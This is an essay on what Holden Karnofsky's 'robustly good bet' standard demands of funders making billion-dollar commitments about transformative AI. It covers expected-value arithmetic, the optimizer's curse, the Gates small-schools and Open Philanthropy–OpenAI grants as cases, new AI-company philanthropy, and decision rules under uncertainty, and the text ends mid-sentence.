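# What "robustly good bet" should mean for large philanthropic commitments about the future of AI

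## Where does the phrase come from, and what does it ask of a funder?

A "robustly good bet" is a financial commitment that looks good on the best analysis and discussion reasonably available, with no good known objection left unexamined. Holden Karnofsky gave the phrase this meaning in February 2022, when he was co-head of Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He was thinking specifically about whether to spend billions of dollars on changing how advanced AI arrives. Nobody can run a trial of such a decision first, and a funder who gets it wrong may do as much harm as they hoped to do good.

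Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL. The money went to global health, animal causes, AI safety and the effective altruism movement, whose members try to steer donations to where they do the most good. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the edited record of a July 2026 discussion, chief executive Alexander Berger also lists medical research for the global poor and advocacy for more housing.

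### Why missing answers held up the money

The definition is in a footnote to Karnofsky's *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022). He calls this "the most important century" on the premise that it will probably see transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. An example would be a "virtual scientist", a system that could automate most research and quickly produce very advanced technologies.

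Karnofsky thought the field was short of people working on such questions, and he wrote the post partly to correct a belief among effective altruists that plenty of people were already doing so and that the shortage was of money, power and connections. He estimated that all the organisations in the field together employed fewer than 20 people full time on the questions he listed. Until people made progress on those questions, he expected to find few well-aimed ways to spend money on the arrival of transformative AI, though he still thought it worth building up funds in the meantime.

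His main example is the difficulty of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. If good arguments showed that alignment will be very hard, funders could pay to spread those arguments and to push developers and governments to coordinate. If good arguments showed that it will be manageable, funders could instead help the countries or laboratories most likely to use the technology wisely to develop it faster. Either programme could absorb a huge amount of money, and each would partly undo the other.

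Karnofsky's appendix, *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, describes a trade-off that funders face. Most things a funder can do to put transformative AI "in the right hands" also risk speeding up its development and intensifying the race to build it first. But most efforts to promote caution risk making careful developers fall behind, because they are the most likely to listen. He thought that some helpful actions avoid this trade-off, and that a clearer view of how hard alignment is would open up many more.

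The footnote is about a related question, how to value what he called medium-run or intermediate outcomes. These are outcomes that a funder could pay to make more likely and that matter because of their effect on the long run. He gave three kinds of example.

- Transformative AI first appears in country A rather than country B.
- Company A develops it first rather than company B.
- It arrives five years sooner, or five years later, than it otherwise would have.

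A funder could build up the AI field in a chosen country, support companies with particular properties, or pay for advocacy to slow the whole field down. Karnofsky guessed that a funder could spend billions productively on many such outcomes. But the funder would first want to feel that doing so was "at least a somewhat robustly good bet".

### The arithmetic of such a bet

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 10% chance of paying $100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $10. The sign of a bet is whether its expected value, after subtracting the cost, is positive or negative. The ticket's sign is positive at a price of $8 and negative at $12, though the buyer may still win. A lottery's probabilities are printed in its rules, but for the arrival of transformative AI a funder has only credences,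 which are the probabilities a person gives to claims. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain.

An intermediate outcome has value because it shifts the odds of the long-run outcomes that follow. Karnofsky's list of those includes a future about as good as possible, one about as bad as possible, a world run by misaligned AI, and various middling worlds. If *I* is the intermediate outcome and *j* runs over the long-run ones, then

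value of *I* = Σ over *j* of [P(*j* if *I*) − P(*j* if not *I*)] × V(*j*)

where P is the funder's credence and V the value they place on the outcome. To get the value of the bet, the funder multiplies this by the amount by which the money raises the probability of *I*, and subtracts whatever good the same money would have done elsewhere.

A grant that looks good to one funder can easily look bad to another who agrees about every probability, as these invented figures show. Suppose that if company A develops transformative AI first, there is a 50% chance of a very good future, a 10% chance of a world run by misaligned AI and a 40% chance of a stable but mediocre world under unreflective rulers. If company B is first, the chances are 55%, 30% and 15%. Both funders value the very good future at 100 and the misaligned one at 0. The first values the mediocre world at 40, which gives an expected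 value of 66 for company A and 61 for company B, and should prefer A. The second values it at 0, which gives 50 and 55, and should prefer B.

Suppose $2 billion raises A's chance of being first by two percentage points, at B's expense. Before subtracting the cost, the first funder counts a gain of 0.1 and the second a loss of 0.1. Better execution would only increase the second funder's loss, to 0.2 if the campaign were twice as effective. Karnofsky's guess that billions could be spent *productively* on such goals is therefore no argument for spending them, because it is about how far money can change an outcome and leaves open whether the change would be good.

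Open Philanthropy had tried to do this arithmetic. In work led by Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, a team built one rough spreadsheet covering each country's default odds of a "decisive lead" in AI, how various interventions would change those odds, and the odds of different outcomes if a particular country leads. Karnofsky described the result as hard to follow and "probably brittle", because small modelling choices might change the answer a great deal. He thought people would be right to mock a funder who relied on it, in that form, for high-stakes decisions. The team was using it to find conclusions that stayed fairly stable when the assumptions changed, and to identify the assumptions most worth investigating. So although the model could produce an expected value, Karnofsky did not regard a positive figure from it as enough.

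### The definition, taken apart

In the footnote, Karnofsky explained that by "robustly good bet" he meant one that looks good judged by "the best reasoning, analysis and discussion that can reasonably be done", not one that "has no downside". He added that he would not want to start spending billions on a goal while he felt there were "good extant arguments against doing so that hadn't been well considered".

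This gives a funder a positive test and a negative one. The bet must come out ahead once the funder has done the analysis (the positive test), and the funder must have dealt with every good objection already on record (the negative test). A plan passes only the positive test if a careful report favours it on balance but overlooks a serious published criticism. It passes only the negative test if the funder works through every known criticism and finds that the plan looks bad.

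Three words keep the demand achievable. "Somewhat", in the main text, lets a funder act on a case that is fairly strong but not overwhelming. "Reasonably" limits the effort, so a funder need not do every further study that is possible. How much study is reasonable is a separate dispute, and depends on the sum and the consequences of waiting. "Extant" limits the objections to those that exist, so a funder is not at fault for missing an argument that nobody has made yet. An argument that someone has stated, or that a competent search would turn up, does count, even if the funder has never seen it.

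Considering only extant objections may look lax in a field where one new argument, which effective altruists call a crucial consideration, could overturn everything. Karnofsky's reply can be pieced together from elsewhere in the same post, where he observed that as far as he could tell nobody had found a revolutionary one in over a decade, although the people who found the early ones were still around and looking. This is only partly reassuring. By his own account, hardly anyone outside his team was working directly on the value of intermediate outcomes, so a plan could pass the negative test simply because few people have looked for objections. The positive test guards against this by referring to the discussion that *can* reasonably be done. Where that discussion has not happened, a funder with billions to spend can pay for it.

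None of this requires certainty. Karnofsky asked researchers for "well-argued, best-guess answers", and his funder ordinarily tolerates a great deal of failure. Berger calls this hits-based giving and compares it to venture capital: perhaps 1% of the bets in a portfolio produce all its value. If one grant in a hundred returns 300 times its cost and the rest return nothing, the portfolio returns three times what went in, and each grant was a good bet even though it would very probably fail. A failed research grant usually wastes only its own cost, but a successful push for the wrong country to lead in AI leaves the world worse off. A funder betting on which country leads should therefore examine more closely whether success would do good or harm, but still need not be certain of the result.

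The funder also doesn't have to persuade the critics. Karnofsky put the condition in terms of his own judgement (what he "still felt"), and he asked that the arguments be well considered, not that the critics withdraw them. He hoped that people with different values might find a set of valuations they could all gain by acting on, but he listed this as a research question, not a condition of spending. The weakness is that funders who judge their own diligence may be too generous.

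A bet can meet the standard even if the funder expects it to do some harm. For example, a funder wants to help a careful company, and someone objects that the company's rivals will respond by racing harder. The funder investigates, concludes that the extra racing would cancel about a fifth of the benefit, and goes ahead. That bet can still meet the standard, but it would fail if the funder had heard the objection and never tried to estimate how large the harm would be.

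The standard also applies specifically to the *start* of a path of spending billions. Before that point, a funder can still pay for research, forecasts, small grants and experiments, which are largely what Karnofsky was asking for. Large commitments are different partly because they affect more than the funder's budget. Discussing a possible $1 billion prize for an alignment result, he noted that it would compete for limited attention and draw researchers away from their existing work, and that it would be unfortunate to launch one and soon realise that another prize would have been better.

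### The sums now at stake

In 2022 Karnofsky estimated that the major longtermist funders, who give great weight to the distant future, together had tens of billions of dollars. AI companies have since created far larger pools of money, but little of it has been given out yet, and much of it is meant for purposes other than the outcomes he listed.

The largest belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. A tax filing valued its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity has, according to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (Slashdot, 2026). In October 2025 the Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the problems that more capable AI brings. It gave no time frame (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation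 pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). In March 2026 its chair wrote that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, partly as a first instalment of the $25 billion (Taylor, 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*).

The Foundation appears to be keeping to that plan. On 4 December 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. It had given about $41 million in 2025 and $7.6 million in 2024. The increase is steep, but $1 billion is only 0.6% of the assets in the filing, and at $1 billion a year the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend. Most of the money will not be a bet on how transformative AI arrives. Taylor listed four programmes, covering disease, jobs, AI resilience and local communities.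 The safety of AI models is one of three initial concerns within the resilience programme, along with biosecurity and the effects of AI on children.

The seven founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. In late October 2026, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued their shares at about $99 billion, based on the latest private price. Anthropic then went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which made the pledge worth $112 billion. Its value had risen by some 40% within about a month without any founder promising a larger share, and it could fall in the same way. The founders can also change their minds, since the company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

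In October 2026 the company announced its own commitment, a fund that will receive 5% of its shares if stockholders approve, with a further 2% at the board's discretion each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The first 5% would be worth about $75 billion at the flotation valuation. Together with the founders' pledge and a scheme that matches employees' gifts, this means roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares are to serve public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using the fund's Anthropic equity for lobbying or political giving. This matters for Karnofsky's examples, because a funder who concluded that the best bet was to lobby for a change in the law could not draw on that equity.

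The best-known estimate of how much this could add to giving each year is by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (May 2026), she valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake at about $220 billion. Including Anthropic's founders and employees brought her total to roughly $370 billion, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If the holders give away 10% a year, that is $37 billion annually, and it could approach $100 billion if valuations double and the rate of giving rises. In July, a contributor to the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* used this range to argue for a large vaccination programme.

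Berger thinks the estimate is reasonable as an order of magnitude. He put the assets at perhaps $400 billion and thought giving away 10% a year was not a crazy assumption. But he stressed that everything depends on the share prices of two volatile companies, and that even $40 billion a year would add less than 10% to American charitable giving. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who took part in the same discussion, thought the figure might be far too high or far too low. He said that wealthy people have tended to give away 1% to 1.5% a year, and that their advisers steer them towards donor-advised funds, which provide an immediate tax deduction but don't require any payout. On the other hand, donors who believe that AI will bring general abundance within 10 or 20 years have a strong reason to spend before then.

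The rate of giving matters as much as the share price. On $400 billion, giving 10% a year would be $40 billion, the 5% that American law requires of private foundations would be $20 billion, and Reich's lower range would be $4 billion to $6 billion. Reich's percentages describe private fortunes, though, and much of the $400 billion already belongs to a charity, so that last comparison is partly unfair to the donors. Berger also believed that donor-advised funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Still, the OpenAI Foundation's first year of large grants was below even Reich's range, and until donors give faster, Ransohoff's $37 billion is better read as what they could give than as a forecast.

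Coefficient Giving's budget is small compared with these sums. Berger expected it to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it a one-off increase for the health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. That leaves roughly $1 billion for everything else, including AI. Its grant to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, was $36.6 million. Karnofsky framed the standard at Coefficient Giving, where spending "billions of dollars on X" would take several years of the whole remaining budget. The new donors could reach that sum with a small part of their assets.

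Those donors also hold shares in the companies whose conduct they might pay to influence. TNW pointed out that if AI shares fall, the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies falls too. In choosing between company A and company B, a foundation endowed with one developer's stock also has a financial reason to discount the arguments for backing a competitor or nobody, because it has more to give away if that developer pulls ahead. Moskovitz and Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. That removed their own financial interest, but any charity that holds such shares still gains when the price rises.

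## Why is "it has no obvious downside" the wrong test?

When Karnofsky defined a robustly good bet, he rightly ruled out the reading "it has no obvious downside." Some donors may prefer that test because it takes less work than his standard, but it will lead them to turn down good bets whose downsides are easy to see and to accept bad ones because nobody has looked for the downsides.

### Costs in plain sight

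Most large actions on AI have an obvious downside. Money that helps the "right hands" to lead may speed up the race, as Karnofsky pointed out. A campaign for caution may give the lead to developers who ignore it. A funder who rejects every option with an obvious downside could fund neither.

Doing nothing also has an obvious downside. In *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky wrote that the difficulty of alignment could stay unclear for a long time by default, and that an earlier answer could unlock work that would be very valuable to start soon. A funder who doesn't spend the money gives up that work, while companies and governments keep deciding how AI arrives.

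In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky said that everything a philanthropist does has unintended side effects, and that avoiding harm above all else was not the goal. Before a big decision, his staff tried to understand the downsides until further work turned up little new. If the upsides still looked larger, they generally went ahead, though he said they tended to be "a little bit conservative" about negative effects.

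An invented example shows what a funder would lose by following a stricter rule. The funder can spend $1 billion on a campaign that faces one serious objection. If the objection is wrong, the campaign does 10 units of good, and if it is right, the campaign does 5 units of harm. After studying the question, the funder thinks there is a 70% chance that the objection is wrong.

expected value = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5

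The campaign's expected value becomes negative if that chance drops below one in three, so the funder has some room for error. If the best analysis would have given 40% instead of 70%, the campaign is still worth 1 unit.

Suppose the same $1 billion could pay for a rival plan that cannot hurt anyone and does 0.2 units of good. Under the no-downside rule, the funder must choose the rival and give up 5.3 units of good in expectation. The rival is better only if the objection has less than about a 35% chance of failing.

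A funder might reasonably give harm more weight than benefit, since the people who would suffer from a failed campaign never agreed to it. But this doesn't justify the rule. If the funder counts harm double, the campaign is still worth 4 units, and its value stays positive until the chance of harm reaches one in two. To bring the campaign's value down to zero, the funder would have to count harm nearly five times as heavily as benefit. Refusing any plan with a downside in effect gives harm infinite weight.

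### Harms that nobody has looked for

The example assumes that the rival is harmless, but a real funder knows only that no one has found any harm so far. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rival has an overlooked flaw that would do 5 units of harm. That lowers its expected value from 0.2 to −0.05. The same risk would lower the campaign's expected value only from 5.5 to 5.25. This comparison is somewhat generous to the campaign, because a plan that changes more of the world probably has larger hidden flaws, but it shows that even a small risk of harm can outweigh a tiny benefit.

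The number of harms a review finds depends on how thorough it is. Suppose a plan has four real harms, and a quick review has a 20% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the review will miss all four 41% of the time. A thorough review with a 90% chance of finding each harm will miss all four once in 10,000 times. A funder who wants plans with no obvious downside will therefore tend to pick the ones that have been examined least. Staff who want a plan approved also have a reason to keep the review short.

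This matters a lot for AI, where few people have been looking. In 2022 Karnofsky knew of fewer than ten people trying to produce research that would substantially change readers' minds about how hard alignment is.

The money also has other uses. If the funder's ordinary grants would turn $1 billion into 3 units of good, choosing the harmless rival loses 2.8 units. Nobody would notice this loss, because the people the grants would have helped don't know that they missed anything. The campaign also has to beat the ordinary grants. It does so by 2.5 units if the objection has a 70% chance of failing, but that chance now has to be above 53%, rather than just above one in three, for the campaign to be worth choosing.

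The no-downside rule may be sensible for a grant of a few thousand dollars, because a proper search for harms would cost more than the grant, but that reason doesn't apply to a grant of $1 billion.

### Why the best-looking plan tends to disappoint

If a funder drops the rule and simply chooses the plan with the highest estimated value, that plan will usually turn out worse than its estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when the estimates are neither too high nor too low on average. This is because some estimates are too high by chance and others too low, and the highest one is more likely to be too high.

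The proof is short. Let μ be the true value of an option and *v* the estimate of it. The funder chooses option *k*, which has the highest estimate, while the option that is really best is *m*. Then

μ(*k*) − *v*(*k*) ≤ μ(*k*) − *v*(*m*) ≤ μ(*m*) − *v*(*m*)

The first step holds because *k* has the highest estimate, and the second because *m* has the highest true value. Since the estimates are unbiased, the last term averages zero, so the first term, which is the funder's surprise on learning the truth, averages zero or less. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that this surprise averages exactly zero only if the funder is certain to pick the best option.

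The effect grows with the number of options. In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Luke Muehlhauser quotes figures from an AI textbook. If three options all have a true value of zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 0.85 too high on average. With thirty options, it will be about 2 too high. A funder who compares thirty ways to influence the arrival of AI should therefore trust the highest estimate less than one who compares three.

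One of Muehlhauser's readers made the point with boxes of gold coins. One box had a reliable label that read 50. The other nine each held 45 coins, but their labels showed the true number plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of those labels read 60. Anyone who chose that box got five fewer coins than the reliably labeled box held.

Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, corrects a simulation error that made the disappointment in their original figures too small. When the true values of the options were one unit apart, the average disappointment was 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported. The chooser picks the best option 73% of the time in that case, so even someone who usually chooses well should expect the result to fall short of the estimate.

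Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the funder believed about plans of this kind before the analysis. If both the prior and the noise follow bell curves and the prior has a mean of 0, then

adjusted value = estimate × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance)

With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, an estimate of 5 shrinks to 5 × 1/5 = 1. The plan's true value still has about a 13% chance of being negative. A second plan with an estimate of 3 and a noise variance of 0.5 shrinks to 2, so the funder should prefer it.

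Karnofsky had made a similar case earlier in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He was answering people who thought that GiveWell, which he co-founded, gave too much weight to strong evidence and too little to high apparent expected value. With the same prior, if an estimate and the standard deviation of its error are both *X*, the adjusted value is *X* ÷ (1 + *X*²). An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, while an estimate of 100 becomes about 0.01. A very large estimate based on guesswork can therefore deserve less weight than a modest one.

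The weak part of this remedy is the prior. If the funder's prior is more spread out than the true distribution, as is likely when they know little, some of the bias remains. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) disputes the Bayesian solution that Muehlhauser had called straightforward. Choosing a prior is very hard for AI because no one has a record of past billion-dollar attempts to change who builds transformative AI. A funder might centre the prior on zero, but only by guessing that attempts to steer a technology do about as much harm as good.

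A second remedy, which needs no prior, is for the funder to ask two teams for separate estimates, choose a plan using only the first team's figures, and rely on the second team's figure for what the plan will achieve. The second figure played no part in the choice, so the choice has not inflated it. This works only if the teams make different mistakes, and two groups of effective altruists who have read the same essays will probably make many of the same ones.

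Looking for objections also helps because it makes the estimate less noisy. Suppose that a serious search reduces the noise variance in the first example from 4 to 1 and lowers the estimate from 5 to 3. The adjusted value rises from 1 to 1.5, so the funder has a better reason to spend the money even though the reported estimate is lower.

### Arguments that reverse a plan

The errors discussed so far are scattered around the right answer. A plan can also be wrong because the funder has missed a crucial consideration. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed such considerations in his 2014 talk "Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy".

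One of his examples is whether to vote. A citizen decides to vote to help the better candidate win. Then they realize that one vote will almost certainly change nothing, so they might as well stay at home. Then they notice that a deciding vote would affect millions of people, which may make up for the tiny chance of casting one. Each step is reasonable but reverses the one before, and someone who stops after the second can't tell from the argument so far that a third is coming.

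Bostrom thought that people who try to improve the very long-run future are in much the same position. They have already been through several such reversals and have little reason to think the latest is the last. He advised them not to rush into anything irreversible, to fund more analysis, and to assume that the gains from any new conclusion are smaller than they look. The no-downside rule doesn't protect a funder from these reversals, because a harm can't be obvious if it depends on an argument nobody has thought of yet.

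Karnofsky took a calmer view in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*. Like many effective altruists, he had been through a run of reversals. He learned that money does more good in poor countries than at home, then that helping animals might offer bigger opportunities, and then that reducing threats to humanity's survival might offer bigger ones still. He believed that all of these ideas dated from the movement's very early days or before. Bostrom's essay on the value of the distant future, "Astronomical Waste", came out in 2003, eight years before effective altruism had a name. Karnofsky knew of no new idea of this kind in over a decade, although it seems natural to expect more after such a run. He suspected that people had already found the easy ones.

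His other argument was that if someone did discover a cause that now sounds absurd, such as the suffering of electrons, a wiser civilisation that had come safely through the arrival of transformative AI would be well placed to deal with it. He compared the present to a life-threatening situation, in which getting out alive is probably the right goal whatever insights come later. But he accepted that there is basically no way to rule out that searching for such ideas is the most valuable activity of all.

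The decade without a new crucial consideration is weak evidence that they are rare. If they turned up at random about once every five years, a decade without one would happen only 14% of the time. If they turned up once every twenty years, it would happen 61% of the time. So the record is evidence against frequent new considerations, but it is quite compatible with one more in the next twenty years.

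His reply also works better for choosing a cause than for choosing a bet. Safe passage through the arrival of AI may well remain the right goal whatever anyone discovers. But a discovery too small to change that goal could still change whether it is good for country A to lead, or for AI to arrive five years later. Karnofsky had already named one such discovery, a good answer on how hard alignment is. A funder who backs either coordination or faster development today is exposed to a reversal that everyone in the field can foresee.

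### The Gates Foundation's small schools

The Gates Foundation's support for small high schools had no obvious downside. From about 2000, the foundation paid American school districts to open small high schools and divide up large ones, so that pupils would know their teachers. In his annual letter for 2009, Bill Gates wrote that the foundation had made more than $2 billion in grants for better high schools over nine years, but that many of the small schools it had backed had not significantly improved their students' results.

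People argued for small schools partly because they appeared so often in lists of the best performers. Howard Wainer and Harris Zwerling explained in 2006 why this proves very little. A school's average score is noisier when fewer pupils take the test, because the typical error in an average is σ ÷ √*n*, where σ is the spread of individual scores and *n* is the number of pupils. If σ is 100 points, the average will typically be off by 20 points at a school that tests 25 pupils, but by only 5 at one that tests 400. Small schools will therefore be overrepresented at both the top and the bottom of any ranking, even if size makes no difference to learning.

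Pennsylvania's results fitted this explanation. Of the state's 1,662 schools, six of the 50 with the highest scores were also among the 50 smallest, about four times as many as expected by chance. Small schools were also unusually common among the lowest-scoring schools, which many enthusiasts missed because they had studied only the winners. This mistake is closely related to the optimizer's curse, since in both cases someone picks from the top of a noisy list and believes the number.

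The formula is nearly three centuries old, so a competent search could have turned up the objection before the foundation spent the money. By Karnofsky's standard, a funder who relied on the rankings without asking a statistician left a good, known objection unexamined. It made no difference that the plan looked harmless. More than $2 billion went into the effort, and the foundation could have spent it on something else.

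Later evidence from New York complicates this story. The city had opened well over a hundred small high schools, many with the foundation's help, and used lotteries to decide admission where too many pupils applied. Researchers could therefore compare pupils who won a place with similar pupils who lost. MDRC, a research organisation whose work on the schools was funded by the Gates Foundation, found that enrolling in one raised the four-year graduation rate by roughly 7 to 9.5 percentage points, depending on which pupils it followed. The economists Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Weiwei Hu and Parag Pathak also used the lotteries and found gains in test scores, graduation and college enrolment.

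So Wainer and Zwerling had refuted an argument for small schools without showing that small schools fail. The New York schools were also new, with freshly chosen staff and their own academic themes, and those features may explain more of the gains than size does. A funder who had taken the objection seriously in 2000 could have kept the idea but paid for lotteries first, to learn which kind of small school was worth copying.

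### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, by contrast, had a downside that critics identified almost at once. The funder was worried about the dangers of advanced AI, and it was giving money to an organisation trying to build it. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) records a grant of $30 million, or $10 million a year for three years, to OpenAI, then a young nonprofit. In return, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance.

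The case depended on that partnership. Open Philanthropy expected general support for OpenAI to do some good, but it hoped to do much more by having a role in how OpenAI approached safety. It wanted to be close to an organisation that was explicitly working towards transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed leading researchers. It thought that OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, fitted this description best. It argued that such organisations would be essential for making safety research possible and respectable, and for shaping policy if transformative AI seemed near.

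Open Philanthropy also explained why the grant was so much larger than its other grants in the field. It thought OpenAI would quite likely be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. It found planning more than ten years ahead very hard, so it preferred to be in a position to respond to many possible futures rather than bet on one line of research. It accepted a relatively small chance of a very large effect. And because OpenAI had other major funding, the grant would not make OpenAI too dependent on a single funder.

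The same document mentions some of the risks. OpenAI had launched with an emphasis on spreading AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might be a promising way to reduce risk, or the opposite if preventing accidents and misuse meant keeping some breakthroughs secret. It no longer knew of a clear disagreement with OpenAI but expected that others might arise. It did not discuss whether its money and name would intensify competition between laboratories.

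By early April 2017, Hoffman had argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research was leading towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). If it was, a credible rival would make DeepMind hurry, and a laboratory that fears a competitor may skip steps instead of stopping to check its work, as it could with a comfortable lead. If it was not, which Hoffman thought more likely, OpenAI was drawing money and attention away from people working directly on alignment. He noted that the grant to OpenAI was Open Philanthropy's largest ever, and larger than its recent grants to four AI safety organisations combined. It would also take up a good part of the time that Karnofsky gave to AI safety.

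Some of Hoffman's readers disputed his facts. One pointed out that Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious research groups before OpenAI existed, so it made little sense to speak of a race between two laboratories. Another thought that DeepMind's victories at the board game Go had done far more to start a race, by alarming governments and scientists in Asia. A third expected people to take safety more seriously when they heard about it from an organisation that was also good at building AI. These replies weaken the claim that OpenAI started a race, but Hoffman could still be right that one more strong competitor made things worse.

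How much the $30 million itself mattered depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. If other donors would have filled the gap, the money sped up OpenAI's work very little, and critics can object only to the diverted attention and the effect of Open Philanthropy's endorsement. If OpenAI would have had to slow down, the money did more harm by speeding up its work, and the board seat had to bring a larger benefit to outweigh it. Neither side quantified any of this in 2017.

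It is unclear whether the grant would have met the standard that Karnofsky wrote down five years later, because of the objection about racing. The grant's visible downside doesn't settle the question, since the board seat might have outweighed it. Hoffman published after the announcement, but the worry about racing was older. Open Philanthropy's own list of sources includes "Should AI Be Open?", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that Hoffman also cites. Open Philanthropy said that explaining its full thinking on the size of the grant would be prohibitively difficult, so its staff may have weighed the objection in private, but outsiders had no way to check.

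The choice of advisers makes private diligence harder to trust. Open Philanthropy consulted other safety organisations and AI laboratories, but two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI. They also lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. To its credit, Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this, but there was still no independent review.

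Karnofsky defended the grant in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview. He agreed that, all else being equal, faster AI progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he said that OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents, and that it probably cared more about the risks than the company he imagined would exist in its place. He called the claim that OpenAI had been a negative force "highly debatable" and did not accept it. He also considered the grant a separate question, because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, not simply to help it grow.

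This is a reasonable defence, but he was hardly neutral. He had proposed to influence OpenAI from its board, so he was partly assessing his own work. He has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, and the Amodeis helped found it after leaving OpenAI. He also didn't estimate how much the money had sped up OpenAI or what the board seat had changed.

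Open Philanthropy had planned to ask about the second of these. It promised informal reviews each year and a deeper one if it considered renewing the grant after three years. The reviewers were to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk. Open Philanthropy listed no question about whether the grant had made other laboratories move faster.

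## How does this meaning compare with other definitions of "robust"?

In Karnofsky's sense, how robust a bet is depends on how thoroughly the funder has examined it. Engineers and economists usually call a plan "robust" if it does acceptably well in many different futures, and a funder can check that with a table of payoffs, without asking anyone for objections. Some philosophers are more interested in whether a belief would survive new evidence. Karnofsky wrote about that too, eight years before his post on AI funding.

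### One table, several winners

Suppose a funder can afford only one of three bets and doesn't know how hard alignment will be. Bet A trains government inspectors to test AI systems. Bet B helps a careful company lead. Bet C helps countries agree in advance on how to govern and share the technology. The invented payoffs below measure how much good each bet does compared with making no bet.

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard but solvable | Nobody solves alignment in time |
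|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bet B | 1 | 10 | −2 |
| Bet C | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Bet B helps little if alignment is easy, because any company could then solve it. It helps a lot if a careful company can use its lead to solve alignment. If nobody can solve it in time, the money only makes the danger arrive sooner.

Write *u*(*x*, *s*) for the payoff of bet *x* in future *s*. The least controversial rule is dominance. Bet *x* dominates bet *y* if it does at least as well in every future and better in at least one:

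*u*(*x*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*y*, *s*) for every *s*, and *u*(*x*, *s*) > *u*(*y*, *s*) for some *s*

If one bet dominates all the others, a funder can take it without estimating any odds. No bet dominates here, because each is the best one in some future.

Under maximin, the funder compares the worst results and chooses the bet whose worst result is best:

choose the *x* with the largest min over *s* of *u*(*x*, *s*)

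The worst results are 2 for A, −2 for B and 0 for C, so the funder chooses A. As with the no-downside test, the size of the possible gains makes no difference. The funder would still choose A if C yielded 6,000 in the first future.

A funder who cares about missed opportunities can use regret instead. The regret of a bet in a given future is the best payoff available there minus the bet's own payoff, and the funder tries to keep the largest regret small:

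*r*(*x*, *s*) = [max over *y* of *u*(*y*, *s*)] − *u*(*x*, *s*)

choose the *x* with the smallest max over *s* of *r*(*x*, *s*)

The best payoffs in the three futures are 6, 10 and 2. Subtracting each bet's payoffs from these gives regrets of 4, 8 and 0 for A, 5, 0 and 4 for B, and 0, 6 and 2 for C. B has the smallest maximum regret, at 5, so a funder who wants to minimize maximum regret chooses B, even though it is the only bet that can do harm.

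Satisficing means settling for a result that is good enough. The funder sets a threshold *t* and chooses the bet that reaches it in the most futures:

choose the *x* with the largest number of *s* for which *u*(*x*, *s*) ≥ *t*

A funder could justify any of the three bets by changing the threshold. With a threshold of 3, C succeeds in two futures, B in one and A in none. With a threshold of 1, A succeeds in all three futures, and B and C succeed in two each. With a threshold of 7, only B succeeds in any future.

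If the funder gives each future the same probability, the expected values are 2 for A, 3 for B and 3.33 for C, so the funder should choose C. But C's advantage is slight. If the probability of the middle future rises from 33% to 37%, with the other two still equally likely, B has the higher expected value.

The last rule is for a funder who can't settle on one set of odds. Let *P* be the set of probability assignments that the funder takes seriously. The funder approves a bet only if it is best under all of them:

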